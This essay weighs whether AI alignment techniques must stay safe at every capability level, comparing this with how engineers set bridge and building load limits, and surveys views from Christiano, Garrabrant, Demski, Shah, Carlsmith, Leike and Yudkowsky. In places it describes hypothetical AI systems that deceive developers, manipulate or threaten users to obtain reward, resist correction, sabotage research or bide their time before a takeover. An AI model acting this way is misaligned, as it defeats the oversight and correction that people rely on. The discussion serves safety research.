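# Must an Alignment Guarantee Hold at Every Level of AI Capability?

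## What a guarantee at every level of capability would promise

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend. Some researchers in the field hold that a safety technique should keep working however capable the AI becomes. Critics answer that engineers don't certify bridges for unlimited weight, since enough loaded trucks will bring down any bridge, and nobody blames the designer for that. Defenders reply that the load on a safety technique comes from the AI itself, so a margin chosen in advance gives no protection against an AI cleverer than its designers.

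In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike and colleagues (2018) described alignment as the problem of creating agents (AI systems that act on their own towards a goal) whose behaviour accords with the user's intentions. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, put it more simply in an October 2025 talk, *bringing more expertise to bear on alignment*, saying that AI systems should do what humans want. He added that this leaves open which humans, on which topics, and what "want" means.

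The debate over guarantees is mostly about a failure so bad that those questions hardly matter. In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it.

Capability is how well an AI system can achieve results across many tasks, including ones its designers cannot do or check. An optimizer is a process that searches many options for those that score highest on some measure. A capable optimizer becomes a problem when it finds high-scoring options that its designers would have forbidden if they had thought of them.

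In *Scalable AI control*, an undated essay on Arbital, Christiano describes a simple training technique that is adequate for a weak AI but becomes dangerous as capability rises. The AI is trained by reinforcement learning, in which it learns to do whatever earns it a numerical reward, and the user delivers the reward by pressing a button. With a weak AI, the user can ask for something and reward success. An AI that plans parties better than its user will produce plans that look good to the user, but the parties may not be good. A still more capable AI has reason to manipulate, deceive or threaten the user into pressing the button, because it works for the reward itself.

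### The standard and the order of its quantifiers

Write $T$ for a safety technique, $c$ for a level of capability, and $e$ for the highest chance of catastrophe that people will accept, where a catastrophe is something like AI systems that nobody can correct ending up in control. A capability-independent guarantee consists of grounds for believing this:

$$\text{there is one } T \text{ such that, for every } c,\quad P(\text{catastrophe} \mid T, c) \le e$$

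There is no upper limit on $c$. A capability-indexed assurance uses the same inequality, but only for $c \le C$, where $C$ is a level that somebody has measured. Developers have to renew the assurance before any system passes $C$.

The order of "there is one" and "for every" matters a great deal. "One key opens every lock in the building" is a much bigger claim than "every lock in the building has a key", and a caretaker carrying a ring of fifty keys can make only the smaller one. Suppose that there are just three levels of capability, that $e$ is 1%, and that three techniques leave the following chances of catastrophe (the numbers are invented):

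| Technique | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check the AI's work unaided | 0.5% | 20% | 60% |
| People check it with help from a weaker AI | 2% | 0.7% | 15% |
| The AI explains its own workings to people | 10% | 4% | 0.9% |

Each level has a technique that meets the 1% limit, but no single technique meets it at every level. If someone builds a level-3 system a year before anyone discovers how to make an AI explain its workings, the table is still correct but doesn't help during that year. People who want to proceed level by level therefore need a technique for each level to be found before anyone builds a system at that level. This requires more than the table shows but much less than one technique for all levels, and much of the disagreement is about that difference.

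The three techniques add up to one if people already know all three rows and can measure the level reliably, because they can then apply whichever row works. In practice the lower rows are blank, and filling them in may take a discovery. Christiano's essay draws the line in about this place. He wants techniques that do not need "continuous innovation" to keep pace with AI, but he accepts that they may need some later changes. He would think a technique was great if it made each future system 1% harder to deploy, or took a fixed amount of work to adapt. He objects to a technique that will keep working only with insights nobody has yet had, or with an unknown and possibly very large amount of later work.

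The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the two demands in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025). He uses "safety at all scales" to mean being in a position to scale safely up to the most powerful agents that mature science could build. He notes that people who speak of "scalable" solutions sometimes mean something stricter, that the same techniques must work all the way up. Carlsmith adopts neither as his target, and he thinks nobody should assume that the stricter one is necessary.

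The inequality can mislead because it treats capability as a single number. Arbital's essay states explicitly that AI does not advance along any one scale. A guarantee at "every level" would therefore have to cover every kind of progress, which is a daunting requirement. Christiano tries to cover only simple, foreseeable kinds, such as faster computers and better optimization methods. But he takes these to the extreme, considering a system that literally picks whatever output earns the most reward.

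The limit $e$ also applies to each level separately, while risks accumulate across levels. If the risks are independent, a technique that only just meets a 1% limit at each of twenty successive levels could carry about an 18% chance of catastrophe overall.

### Robustness to scaling up

The stricter demand is usually called robustness to scaling up, a name given in 2018 by Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the alignment of very capable AI. Garrabrant defines a system as robust to scaling up if it does not rely on its own power staying below some level. To test a design, he imagines that the AI really did maximize whatever it is optimizing for and considers what would happen. A design fails if, for instance, its makers added restrictions so that the easiest way to do a task happened to be harmless, because a stronger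 version of the same AI would find a way around them.

Garrabrant wanted this because he thought that AI was near the start of a logistic curve, which climbs slowly, then steeply, then levels off. Large differences in capability can arrive quickly on the steep part, so he expected people to actually build scaled-up versions of today's designs. Someone who thought that AI was about to level off would have much less reason to care. His position was also milder than the one critics usually attack. He conceded that the property is very hard to get, and that people may have to depend on systems without it and take care not to push them too far. In that case, he wanted them at least to know that they were relying on such systems.

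He also named two related properties. A system is robust to scaling down if it fails gracefully when it turns out weaker than its design assumed. It is robust to relative scale if it stays safe when one part outgrows another, for example, when the part that proposes plans becomes much stronger than the part that looks for flaws in them.

A quantilizer shows in simple arithmetic how a system can lack robustness to scaling up. It starts with a stock of options that people consider mostly harmless, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ instead of taking the very best. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, gives the resulting bound in *Recursive Quantilizers II*. If the chance that a random option from the stock is catastrophic is below $r$, the chance that the quantilizer's pick is catastrophic is at most $r/q$. This is because, at worst, every catastrophic option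 scores well enough to land in the top fraction, where catastrophic options make up at most $r/q$ of the total.

Let $r$ be one in a million and let the acceptable risk $e$ be one in a thousand. The quantilizer may then pick from the top thousandth of its options and no further. At the top hundred-thousandth the bound has risen to one in ten. At the top millionth it is 1, which is no bound at all. If harder optimization stands in for greater capability, this is a capability-indexed assurance whose $C$ anyone can work out on paper. (The bound is a ceiling, and the true risk may be far lower. But nobody relying on the bound alone would know that.)

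Demski's own scheme applies quantilization repeatedly, with each round choosing the scores and the safe stock for the next. He points out that the bound then gets worse with every round until it guarantees nothing. He sees one possible remedy. If each round also became better at detecting catastrophes, the risk per round might shrink fast enough to keep the total small. For example, a risk that starts at one in a thousand and halves every round never adds up to more than two in a thousand. Demski could not show that detection would improve enough.

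### Proof, argument and failed search

"Grounds for believing" covers things of very different strength, and people on both sides tend to shift from one to another. A proof derives its conclusion from stated premises. It is attractive here because it can cover every level of capability at once, including those of systems that don't exist and so can't be tested. Its weakness is that the premises may be false. A proof that a bridge will stand under any force below some value is only as good as the engineer's reasons for thinking the forces will stay below that value.

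A convincing argument also has premises, but some of its steps rest on evidence or judgement rather than derivation. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines such an argument for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. Developers would train the agent to be honest through debate, in which a second superhuman system points out flaws in the agent's output, and would keep training it during use so that it stays honest. They aim to show that the agent will not take actions leading to egregious harm "despite being able to do so". An argument that an AI is safe because it is too weak to do damage fails once the AI becomes strong enough. The argument from honesty does not depend on the AI being weak, although one of its premises may still fail at some higher level of capability.

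The alignment team at UK AISI, Irving's institute, made honesty and "asymptotic guarantees" the first focus of its research agenda. An asymptotic claim describes where a process ends up as some quantity, such as the amount of training, grows without limit. This is close to a claim about every level but not the same, because a claim can hold in the limit and still fail at some level along the way.

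A guarantee could also rest on a failed search, in which people try for a long time to think of a way the technique could go wrong and cannot. Christiano expects something closer to this. In *My research methodology*, where he looks for training methods that survive even the worst plausible case, he writes that he does not expect "to literally have a proof-of-safety". At best he expects some convincing arguments and years of trying and failing to find a plausible story of failure, and he allows that experiments could still reveal something everyone had missed.

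A reader's comment under the essay ranks five standards short of proof. Under the weakest, developers accept a technique once they can tell a story about how it works. Under the second, they have looked hard for failures and failure no longer seems the most likely outcome. The third requires that they can find no plausible failure, and the fourth that they can find none that is even logically and physically possible. Under the fifth, they also write out the argument premise by premise, with every premise concrete and very likely true. Christiano replied that there is no sharp line between "plausible" and "possible". He thought a long, unsuccessful search for failures would lead to the written argument, because people who keep finding no story of failure start to ask why there isn't one.

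One good story of how a technique could fail is enough to reject it, but finding no such story is weaker evidence, because it depends on how well the people looking can imagine failures. This limit is a particular worry at levels where the AI would out-think them. Still, one of the standard's best-known advocates has said he does not expect a mathematical proof of safety, although critics say the standard demands one.

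### What the standard leaves out

The standard also does not require certainty. The limit $e$ can be small without being zero, and its size is a separate question from whether the guarantee must hold at every level of capability.

A guarantee of safety at every level of capability is also different from a guarantee of perfect values. Carlsmith uses "complete alignment" for an AI that fully shares the values people would endorse after unlimited reflection. People confuse the two ideas because of a classic argument that nobody could restrain or correct a superintelligent AI, so it would pursue its goals to the extreme, and only exactly the right goals would be safe. Carlsmith doesn't assume this. An AI with quite crude aims might be safe at every level because it reliably accepts correction.

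The inequality also leaves out usefulness, so a machine that never switches on satisfies it perfectly. Most people who want the guarantee want it for systems that remain worth using. Arbital's essay gives the example of a car that learns to drive by copying a human driver. Even a driver who expects the car in front to brake takes hundreds of milliseconds to respond to its brake lights, and the copy will add the same delay however good the learning system becomes. Christiano counts this as a failure to scale, although it involves no treachery, because cars trained in other ways would outperform it.

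Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed testing whether an AI would stay harmless if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome. The AI does not have to keep working in that situation. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky (2016) counts an AI as passing if it detects something strange and then pauses to consult its users or suspends itself to disk. He prefers a design in which the AI itself notices an unvetted gain in capability and waits for approval to one in which programmers watch for such gains, ready to press a pause button. The button works only if the gain is slow enough for a person to react.

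In theory, a reliable halting rule could extend a safety guarantee from a limited range of capability to every level. If developers have shown that a technique is safe up to level $C$, they can add a rule that the system stops whenever it detects that it is above $C$. The combination would then be safe at every level, but only if the rule works in systems that nobody has tested. An AI that has passed $C$ must still recognise that it has done so and stop.

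## How structural engineers set design loads and safety factors

A bridge's weight limit is like a capability-indexed assurance for AI. It covers loads up to a stated figure, and engineers renew it when the traffic or the bridge changes. Whether AI developers can use the same method depends on how engineers set the limit and what they assume when they set it.

European and American engineers follow much the same steps. Europeans start with EN 1990, which sets the principles for all the other Eurocodes. Britain adopted it as BSI's *Eurocode* (2002). The current text is BSI's *Eurocode* (2026), but the older generation still applies in Britain until 30 March 2028. Americans take the loads on buildings from ASCE's *Minimum Design Loads and Associated Criteria for Buildings and Other Structures* (2022), usually called ASCE 7-22. They design bridges to specifications from the American Association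 of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO).

### Listing the loads

Engineers begin by listing the loads the structure will have to carry. Permanent loads include the structure's own weight and its fixed equipment. Variable loads come from people, traffic, wind and snow, and accidental loads come from events such as explosions and vehicle impacts. EN 1990 requires a structure to withstand the loads "likely to occur" during construction and use. Designers must consider normal use, accidents, earthquakes and temporary conditions such as repairs. They must cover all conditions that can reasonably be foreseen, but the requirement does not extend to loads that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

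Permanent loads are fairly easy to estimate because they follow from the dimensions and density of the materials. In the 2002 edition, BSI gives a typical variation of 5% to 10% for these loads. Snow and wind loads are harder to estimate because there is no obvious largest storm, so engineers have to decide how rare a storm to plan for.

### Return periods

A $T$-year load is one so large that the chance of a larger one in any given year is $1/T$. The chance of getting through one year without a larger load is therefore $1 - 1/T$. If the years are independent, the chance of getting through $n$ of them is that number multiplied by itself $n$ times, so the chance of at least one larger load is

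$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{T}\right)^n$$

Engineers often design for the 475-year earthquake. The chance of at least one such earthquake in 50 years is $1 - (474/475)^{50}$, or about 10%. Engineers chose the 10% chance in 50 years first and then solved for the return period $T$, which is why it isn't a round number.

For wind and snow, EN 1990 starts from the 50-year load, which has a 2% chance of being exceeded in any year. It also gives an ordinary building a design life of 50 years. The chance that the building meets a larger load during its life is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. For a bridge with a design life of 100 years, it is about 87%. Most structures will therefore face more than the starting load at some point, so designers multiply that load by a safety factor.

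### Load factors and resistance factors

Suppose a steel member has to carry 100 kN of dead load, which is permanent, and 50 kN of live load, which comes from the building's occupants and contents. (A kilonewton is roughly the weight of 100 kg.) LibreTexts' *Load Combinations for Structural Design* gives the American load combinations from ASCE 7-16, the edition before the current one. One combination is 1.4 times the dead load alone, or 140 kN. Another is 1.2 times the dead load plus 1.6 times the live load, or 200 kN. The live load has the higher factor because it is less predictable. The member's design load is the larger of these two results, 200 kN.

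The engineer then allows for the chance that the member is weaker than it should be. For bending in steel, American practice multiplies the nominal strength $R_n$, the strength calculated from the specified steel and dimensions, by a resistance factor of 0.9:

$$0.9\,R_n \ge 1.2(100) + 1.6(50) = 200 \text{ kN}, \qquad \text{so} \quad R_n \ge 222 \text{ kN}$$

The expected load is 150 kN, so the safety factor is about 1.5.

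The Eurocodes reach a similar place by a slightly different route. Their usual load factors are 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.5 for variable ones, according to Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*. The same member then has a design load of 210 kN. Instead of multiplying strength by a number below 1, European designers divide it by a material factor, which is 1.0 for steel, 1.3 for timber and 1.5 for masonry. The member therefore needs a nominal strength of 210 kN in steel, 273 kN in timber or 315 kN in masonry. The loads haven't changed, but the safety factor has gone from 1.4 to 2.1, mainly because timber and masonry vary more than steel from one piece to the next. (The real margins are larger still. For timber and masonry, the nominal strength is a cautious value that 95% of pieces exceed.)

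The factors came from both statistics and judgement. STRUCTURE magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?* traces the American snow load factor of 1.6 to a 1980 study that averaged the behaviour of snow at eight locations. According to NIST, the US standards institute, the people who write structural codes have to answer "How safe is safe enough?" on behalf of society. For bridges, AASHTO's committees set each load factor so that the multiplied load was two standard deviations above the average, then adjusted the resistance factors until the designs came close to a target reliability. *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications* argues that the best values for both sets of factors are about 10% lower.

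### Checking each way of failing

A member that is strong enough in bending may still buckle, so engineers compare load and strength separately for each way the structure could fail. EN 1990 divides these into two groups. Ultimate limit states threaten people or the structure, and include overturning, rupture, buckling and fatigue. Serviceability limit states include sagging, cracking and vibration that make a structure unpleasant or useless without bringing it down. In each case the engineer looks for the most damaging arrangement of loads, such as a crowd on only half of a floor, and allows for loads that act in slightly different places or directions than planned.

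For explosions and vehicle impacts, there may be no useful record from which to calculate a return period, so designers agree with the client and the authorities on which events to consider. They then try to keep the damage in proportion to its cause. They can tie members together, avoid structures that collapse without warning, or choose a layout that still stands after losing any one member. Designers can use this last option without estimating how likely an explosion is or knowing what would destroy the member, but they must assume that the damage stays local.

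Many bridges have some of this protection anyway. ASPIRE (2008), a magazine about concrete bridges, gives the example of a bridge resting on several parallel girders. As one girder approaches failure it softens, and the concrete deck passes part of its load to the neighbouring girders. The bridge is therefore less likely to fail than any single girder considered alone, which is the case the code's calculations cover.

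### Inspections and posted limits

A bridge's certificate also has to be updated as the bridge ages. US federal rules require a first inspection within three months of opening (eCFR, *Inspection procedures*), and inspectors generally return every two years after that, according to the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). Engineers use the findings to calculate a load rating, the traffic load the bridge can safely carry in its present condition. The inventory level of the rating is the truck weight the bridge can carry regularly, and the operating level is the most it may ever carry.

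A change in the bridge's condition or in the traffic can require a new rating, which engineers must finish within three months. If legal trucks weigh more than the bridge can take, the owner has 30 days to post a lower weight limit. A bridge that can no longer carry 3 tons must close. Engineers must also check the bridges that an especially heavy load will cross under a special permit.

This part of the practice most resembles capability-indexed assurance because it has a measured limit, a deadline for renewing that limit and a level at which use has to stop. It works because people can weigh a truck before it reaches the bridge and most drivers obey the posted weight limit.

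### The reliability index

A safety factor compares the expected strength with the expected load, but it leaves out how much either of them varies. Engineers who write codes therefore use a second measure, the reliability index $\beta$. Write $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ for the average and standard deviation of the resistance, meaning the structure's strength, and $\mu_E$ and $\sigma_E$ for those of the load:

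$$\beta = \frac{\mu_R - \mu_E}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_E^2}}$$

The top line is the average margin between strength and load, and the bottom line is the standard deviation of that margin. The index is therefore the number of standard deviations between the average margin and zero, where the structure fails. If strength and load both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the probability of failure is $\Phi(-\beta)$, the share of a standard normal distribution lying more than $\beta$ standard deviations below its average.

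Suppose that steel members like the one above have an average strength of 250 kN with a standard deviation of 20 kN, since steel is usually somewhat stronger than its nominal value, and that the largest load in 50 years averages 150 kN with a standard deviation of 17 kN. (These figures are invented.) The index is $100/\sqrt{400 + 289}$, or about 3.8, and the chance of failure in 50 years is about 1 in 14,000. If the standard deviation of the load doubles to 34 kN and nothing else changes, the safety factor stays the same, but the index drops to about 2.5 and the chance of failure rises to about 1 in 180.

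An index of 3.8 over 50 years is the minimum that EN 1990 recommends for members of ordinary buildings. The targets vary with what a failure would cost:

| Code and type of structure | Period | Target index | Implied chance that a member fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 1990, greenhouses and farm stores | 50 years | 3.3 | 1 in 2,000 |
| EN 1990, homes and offices | 50 years | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 |
| EN 1990, grandstands and concert halls | 50 years | 4.3 | 1 in 120,000 |
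| AASHTO, bridges | 75 years | 3.5 | 1 in 5,000 |
| ASCE 7-22, ordinary buildings, failure with warning | 50 years | 3.0 | 1 in 700 |

The bridge figures come from AASHTO (2010), and STRUCTURE magazine gives the figure for American buildings as 3 in 100,000 a year. A reliability index depends on the period it covers, so AASHTO's 3.5 over 75 years is equivalent to 4.6 over one year for the same bridge.

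The codes use different statistical models, so the twentyfold difference in the table does not mean that American offices collapse twenty times as often as European ones. EN 1990 describes its probabilities as "only notional", useful for comparing designs but not for predicting how often structures fail. The actual failure rate depends heavily on human error, such as a wrong drawing or a missing bolt, which load factors do not allow for. EN 1990 instead addresses error through measures such as checking calculations. The designer of a greenhouse may check them alone, but for a grandstand the code recommends that a separate organisation do so.

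Designs that follow the Eurocode rules meet even these notional targets only approximately. Köhler and colleagues calculated the reliability index for 810 kinds of design under those rules. With the simplest of the three permitted ways of combining loads, the average was 3.74, close to the target of 3.8, but individual designs ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which correspond to notional failure probabilities of about 1 in 120 and 1 in 300,000. The other two ways gave averages of about 3.5. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* used other assumptions and found averages generally above the target, but the results also varied widely and some designs fell below it.

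Countries differ in which of the three they use, and Köhler's group knew of no evidence that the lower averages had led to more failures. That record is probably a better reason to trust the codes than any of the calculated probabilities, and only a long-established practice can have one.

### Why safety factors differ

The steel member above has a safety factor of about 1.5. Airworthiness rules also use 1.5 for the structure of a passenger aircraft, applied to the largest load designers expect in service. European rules require a factor of at least 12 for the ropes of an ordinary lift with three or more ropes.

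The safety factors for lifts and aeroplanes apply to different kinds of load, so a factor eight times as large does not make a lift eight times as safe. The lift's factor applies to the weight of a full car hanging still, so it has to cover jolts when the car starts and stops, as well as years of wear as the ropes bend over pulleys. Thicker ropes are also cheap. In an aircraft, every extra kilogram means more fuel or fewer passengers for decades, so manufacturers have good reason to learn the loads and materials precisely instead of adding metal. They test structures on the ground, airlines inspect them often, and pilots keep to limits on speed and manoeuvres. With all this knowledge, a fairly small factor is enough.

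*Target Reliability*, guidance from the international Joint Committee on Structural Safety, follows the same reasoning and bases the target on the consequences of failure and the cost of making the structure safer. The recommended chance of failure in one year runs from about 1 in 1,000, where failure would do little harm and safety is expensive, to about 1 in a million, where failure would be serious and safety is cheap. A part that would break suddenly needs a higher reliability target than one that sags first and gives people time to leave. Existing structures usually get a lower target than new ones, because strengthening a finished building costs more than adding strength at the design stage.

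Where the load or the strength is very uncertain, as in many earthquakes, the committee recommends a lower target, because high reliability would be prohibitively expensive. American practice is similar. STRUCTURE magazine's *Are Target Performance Objectives Consistent with Recent Damage Observations?* gives the earthquake target in ASCE 7-22 as a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years, or about 2 in 10,000 a year. For snow and wind, the target for an ordinary building is a 3 in 100,000 chance a year that a single member fails, which is less severe than a collapse.

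Asking AI developers to behave like structural engineers therefore does not always mean asking for more safety, because engineers sometimes accept more risk when a load is poorly understood. But JCSS limits this trade-off by giving targets only for structures whose total cost, including the direct cost of a failure, is up to about ten times the cost of construction. Above that ratio, if the losses are also large in absolute terms, it calls for a full cost-benefit analysis, which may conclude that the structure should not be built.

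### What the method takes for granted

EN 1990 lists some of its assumptions: qualified people design the structure, skilled people build it under supervision, and the owner maintains it and uses it as the designers assumed. The 2026 edition from BSI adds that somebody will inspect the structure. The method also depends on facts about loads so familiar that engineers rarely need to mention them.

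Engineers can measure loads, but they often have little data. The truck loads in AASHTO's 1994 bridge specifications were based on the weights of about 9,000 trucks surveyed in Ontario in 1975, from which analysts had to estimate the heaviest traffic in 75 years. Snow loads require even more extrapolation. The American target implies that a given building fails about once in 30,000 years, but weather records cover well under 150 years and often under 50. Engineers therefore fit a curve to the record and read off values far beyond its end.

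Engineers sometimes have to correct their load estimates. Baltimore's snow usually melts between storms, so its typical loads are low, but a run of heavy storms in unusual cold could leave a lot of snow on roofs. ASCE 7-22 introduced new snow maps based on nearly 8,000 measuring sites, which raised Baltimore's design ground snow load from 40 to 60 pounds per square foot. The old figure had been much too low, but the correction added only about 1% to the cost of a metal building that is especially sensitive to snow. Baltimore County had already raised its own requirement. Engineers could recover from an error that large because they had misjudged the size of a familiar load.

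The formula for the index also assumes that heavy loads and weak members occur independently. Snow, for example, is no more likely to be heavy over a badly welded joint than over a sound one. If the heaviest loads always fell on the weakest members, the two standard deviations in the invented example would add up to 37 kN. The index would fall from 3.8 to 2.7, and the chance of failure would rise from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 290. Engineers do plan for the worst arrangement of the loads on their list, but they do not expect anyone to search for an arrangement that the list leaves out.

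Adding steel strengthens a bridge without making the trucks that cross it heavier, although the bridge must also carry the weight of the added steel. This is why a margin improves safety. If the average strength in the example rises from 250 to 270 kN and nothing else changes, the chance of failure falls from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 400,000. If the average load also rose by 20 kN, the index would still be 3.8, and the extra steel would not have reduced the chance of failure.

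Finally, engineers can learn from collapses. Most of the factors in the first Eurocodes came from long experience of building, supported by statistical theory. Committees could choose factors that produced designs much like structures already known to stand. This approach requires many structures, most of which survive, and engineers who are still there to investigate the failures. In 1967 the Silver Bridge over the Ohio River collapsed and killed 46 people after a single steel link in its suspension chain broke. The disaster led to the national system of bridge inspections in the United States. Inspectors must now examine, from close enough to touch, any steel member in tension whose failure could bring down a bridge.

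## The case that the standard cannot be met and should be dropped

Critics of the capability-independent guarantee think that AI developers, like bridge engineers, should have to promise safety only under stated conditions. Different critics supply different parts of the argument, but together they give it four premises:

1. Engineers in every field certify what they build for stated conditions.
2. "However capable the system becomes" is not a stated condition.
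3. If no technique can meet a demand, the demand does not help anyone choose among the techniques that exist.
4. Researchers who apply the demand anyway will throw out techniques that would make the next systems safer.

The critics' conclusion that researchers should drop the standard doesn't yet follow, because a standard can be impossible to meet and still be necessary. Showing that no drug cures a disease, for example, doesn't show that patients will recover without one. The argument needs a fifth premise, that people can stay safe with something less than the guarantee, and critics give different reasons for believing it.

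### What the practice of other fields shows

Experience in other fields is fairly good evidence that nobody will find an unlimited guarantee for AI. Structural engineers and aircraft designers have had decades, plenty of money and strong reasons to look for better guarantees, but theirs still hold only within stated limits. Such limits are therefore probably hard to avoid, and a young field shouldn't expect to do better.

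The same practice is much weaker evidence that AI developers can do without such a guarantee. Bridge engineers can accept a load limit because they can weigh trucks, close the bridge and learn from a collapse. Critics need to show that AI developers have comparable options before concluding that they can accept a limit too.

There are also exceptions to the claim that no discipline does this. The one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random key of the same length, stays unbreakable however much computing power an eavesdropper has. The guarantee does have conditions, since the key must be truly random, stay secret and never serve for a second message. But none of them limits the eavesdropper's capability. (Keys that long are a nuisance, so most ciphers in use do assume an eavesdropper with limited computing power.)

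The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt expects most worst-case assumptions to make the alignment problem impossible. Under the no-free-lunch theorem, no learning method predicts better than any other when averaged over every possible pattern in the data, so nobody can build a learner that predicts well in every possible world. Steinhardt is more hopeful about assumptions grounded in experiment, many of which he thinks will hold all the way to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

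A reply to Steinhardt pointed out that much depends on what the guarantee promises. Nobody can promise accurate predictions in the worst case, but a learner can promise low regret, which means doing almost as well as the best of a fixed set of advisers. Suppose $N$ advisers each make $T$ yes-or-no predictions. A standard method of weighting their advice, with some randomness in the final choice, makes on average at most

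$$\sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}$$

more mistakes than the best adviser, even if an enemy picks the outcomes. With 10 advisers and 10,000 predictions, that is about 107 extra mistakes. If the best adviser is terrible then the learner will be too, and the guarantee still holds. The author of the reply hoped that "the AI does not deliberately kill people" would turn out to be a modest promise of this kind, but said that it remained to be seen.

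### Shah's rejection of arbitrary scalability

Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, argued for a weaker standard around the start of 2021, in an exchange with Demski in the comments under *Recursive Quantilizers II*. Demski wanted AI systems to learn from human feedback at every level of abstraction: feedback on their answers, on how they judge answers, on how they judge those judgements, and so on without end. Shah thought that a good-enough way of interpreting feedback would do. Demski asked whether any such method would still be good enough however capable the AI became.

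Shah rejected the idea that anyone needs "a method that scales up to arbitrary capability". He would love to have one, but finding one seemed less and less likely to him. The only exceptions he could think of were trivial, such as an AI that treats all feedback as an order to shut down, which is safe but useless. He thought a fixed method might work for systems "well beyond human capabilities", and those systems could then help people design the next generation. Developers would repair the method whenever it stopped working, provided that the AI wasn't merely behaving well until it was strong enough to win.

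The capability limit in Shah's position is still very high. People already struggle to check the work of a system well beyond human ability, so much of the hard problem remains.

Shah also kept part of the "for every" that he seemed to be rejecting. He wrote that any argument for safety needs some property X that survives each time an AI modifies itself, learns something new or builds a successor, so X "has to scale arbitrarily far". X might be corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction. Developers can start with a cautious version that makes the AI less useful and relax it later, but X can't hold in normal times and fail when a pandemic arrives. Shah's approach therefore doesn't need one technique that works at every level of capability, but it does need every generation of AI to pass X on to the next, which is also a claim without an upper limit if there is no last generation.

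Demski would have accepted the lower ceiling if it had been at or below human level. He thought a system only slightly smarter than any human, with slightly wrong values, could do lasting damage, because society gives enormous rewards to whoever is a little better than everyone else. Such a system might also push alignment research in the wrong direction. Shah asked why the cleverest and most powerful people with horrifying values had never endangered humanity's survival. Demski answered that they had lived in less risky times and had not grown up inside an AGI laboratory.

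Shah's main objection was that Demski's argument started at a point where the developers had already failed. Developers can choose how to train the system, inspect its reasoning, test it in imagined situations and use earlier versions to help understand later ones. He expected any bad behaviour with much effect on the system's performance to show up along the way. Demski doubted that developers could measure capability well enough to know which tools were adequate, but he conceded that arguments meant to hold at every scale are hard to make. He still leaned towards them because arguments for one particular scale are also hard to make, except at scales where people can already run experiments. If Demski is right, requiring a guarantee only up to some level of capability saves less work than it seems to, because developers still need grounds for trusting their tools at a level nobody has tried.

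Shah was still optimistic when Rob Wiblin interviewed him in December 2025 for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He thinks ordinary alignment techniques will probably prevent catastrophe. He doesn't base this on the good behavior of today's models, because the problems that first worried him, such as overseeing an AI whose arguments people can't follow, have hardly arisen yet. His optimism rests partly on the length of the tasks used in training. Developers may accidentally reward cheating, but the tasks last a week or a month at most, so he expects the AI to learn to seek a high score at the end of the week. Taking over the world would require a much longer-term goal. He admits that nobody has ruled out short-term deceit growing into something more ambitious.

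He also accepts that AIs will at some point become strong enough to take over, and that safety techniques have to work both before and after that point. An AI that knows where the point lies could wait for it. In *rohinmshah's Shortform*, a thread of his brief comments, he argues that this step is much smaller than the one from Google's Gemini 3 model to superintelligence. That may well be true, but developers still can't fully test the smaller step in advance.

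### How capable must an aligned system be?

Carlsmith thinks people often wrongly picture success as building an AI to which they would happily hand arbitrary power, or whose values they would happily see pursued without limit. Since such an AI would accept no further correction, its designers would need to foresee every mistake they might later want to fix. Carlsmith agrees that this would be extremely hard, but he considers that much control over the future unrealistic and unnecessary. Even with humans in charge, nobody controls it so tightly, and people don't usually think a good future depends on doing so.

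He would count the alignment problem as solved if people avoided an AI takeover and got the main benefits of superintelligence, including some from superintelligent agents. The agents would not need to share human values, and people might use other systems to keep them in check. Large numbers of AIs only somewhat smarter than humans might also provide many of the benefits at lower risk.

This is a good objection to giving an AI arbitrary power, but the guarantee requires only that a very capable AI stay safe, and such an AI might have little power. Carlsmith's target still includes agents vastly more capable than people. He also thinks it plausible that only a superintelligent agent can stop another one, in which case people would depend on the motives of at least some such agents.

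Jan Leike argues that people only need to align an AI good enough to do alignment research, which can then find ways to align its successors. People would check its work, which he expects to be easier than doing the research themselves. In 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team, which Leike co-led, set out to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher on this basis. If he is right, developers only need a guarantee that holds up to about the level of a good researcher.

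Shah agrees that AI will speed up this work. Later in the December 2025 interview reproduced in *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, he says that ordinary alignment research looks very much like research on making AI more capable, so an AI that accelerates one should accelerate the other if developers are willing to devote the computing power to it. He is less sure that AI would accelerate governance, which takes different skills. He dislikes the phrase "do our alignment homework" and compares using AI this way to hiring staff. One risk in hiring is that someone's work may look good only because the employer is bad at judging it, and he thinks such risks are more severe with AI.

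Yudkowsky thinks the level of capability Leike needs does not exist. In a 2021 discussion, he and Shah disagreed about whether weak systems could do such powerful work. According to Yudkowsky, AIs that do better alignment research than people are dangerous because of the work itself, however they do it, and asking for a safe one is like asking for "nonwet water". Shah was more hopeful. In the email Yudkowsky was answering, Shah had written that many partial methods raise the level of intelligence at which a failure would be fatal. For example, developers could build a system that states plans without carrying them out. Its plans could cause a disaster only if they were too complicated for the people following them to notice where they led. Shah thought there was a fair chance that such methods would work for long enough.

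Leike's argument therefore depends on a gap between the level at which AI becomes really useful for alignment research and the level at which it becomes too dangerous to use. The gap may exist, but bridges are not evidence for or against it. A commenter in Shah's thread also worried that, even without treachery, an AI cleverer than people could still be sloppy and produce convincing theoretical work with mistakes that nobody catches.

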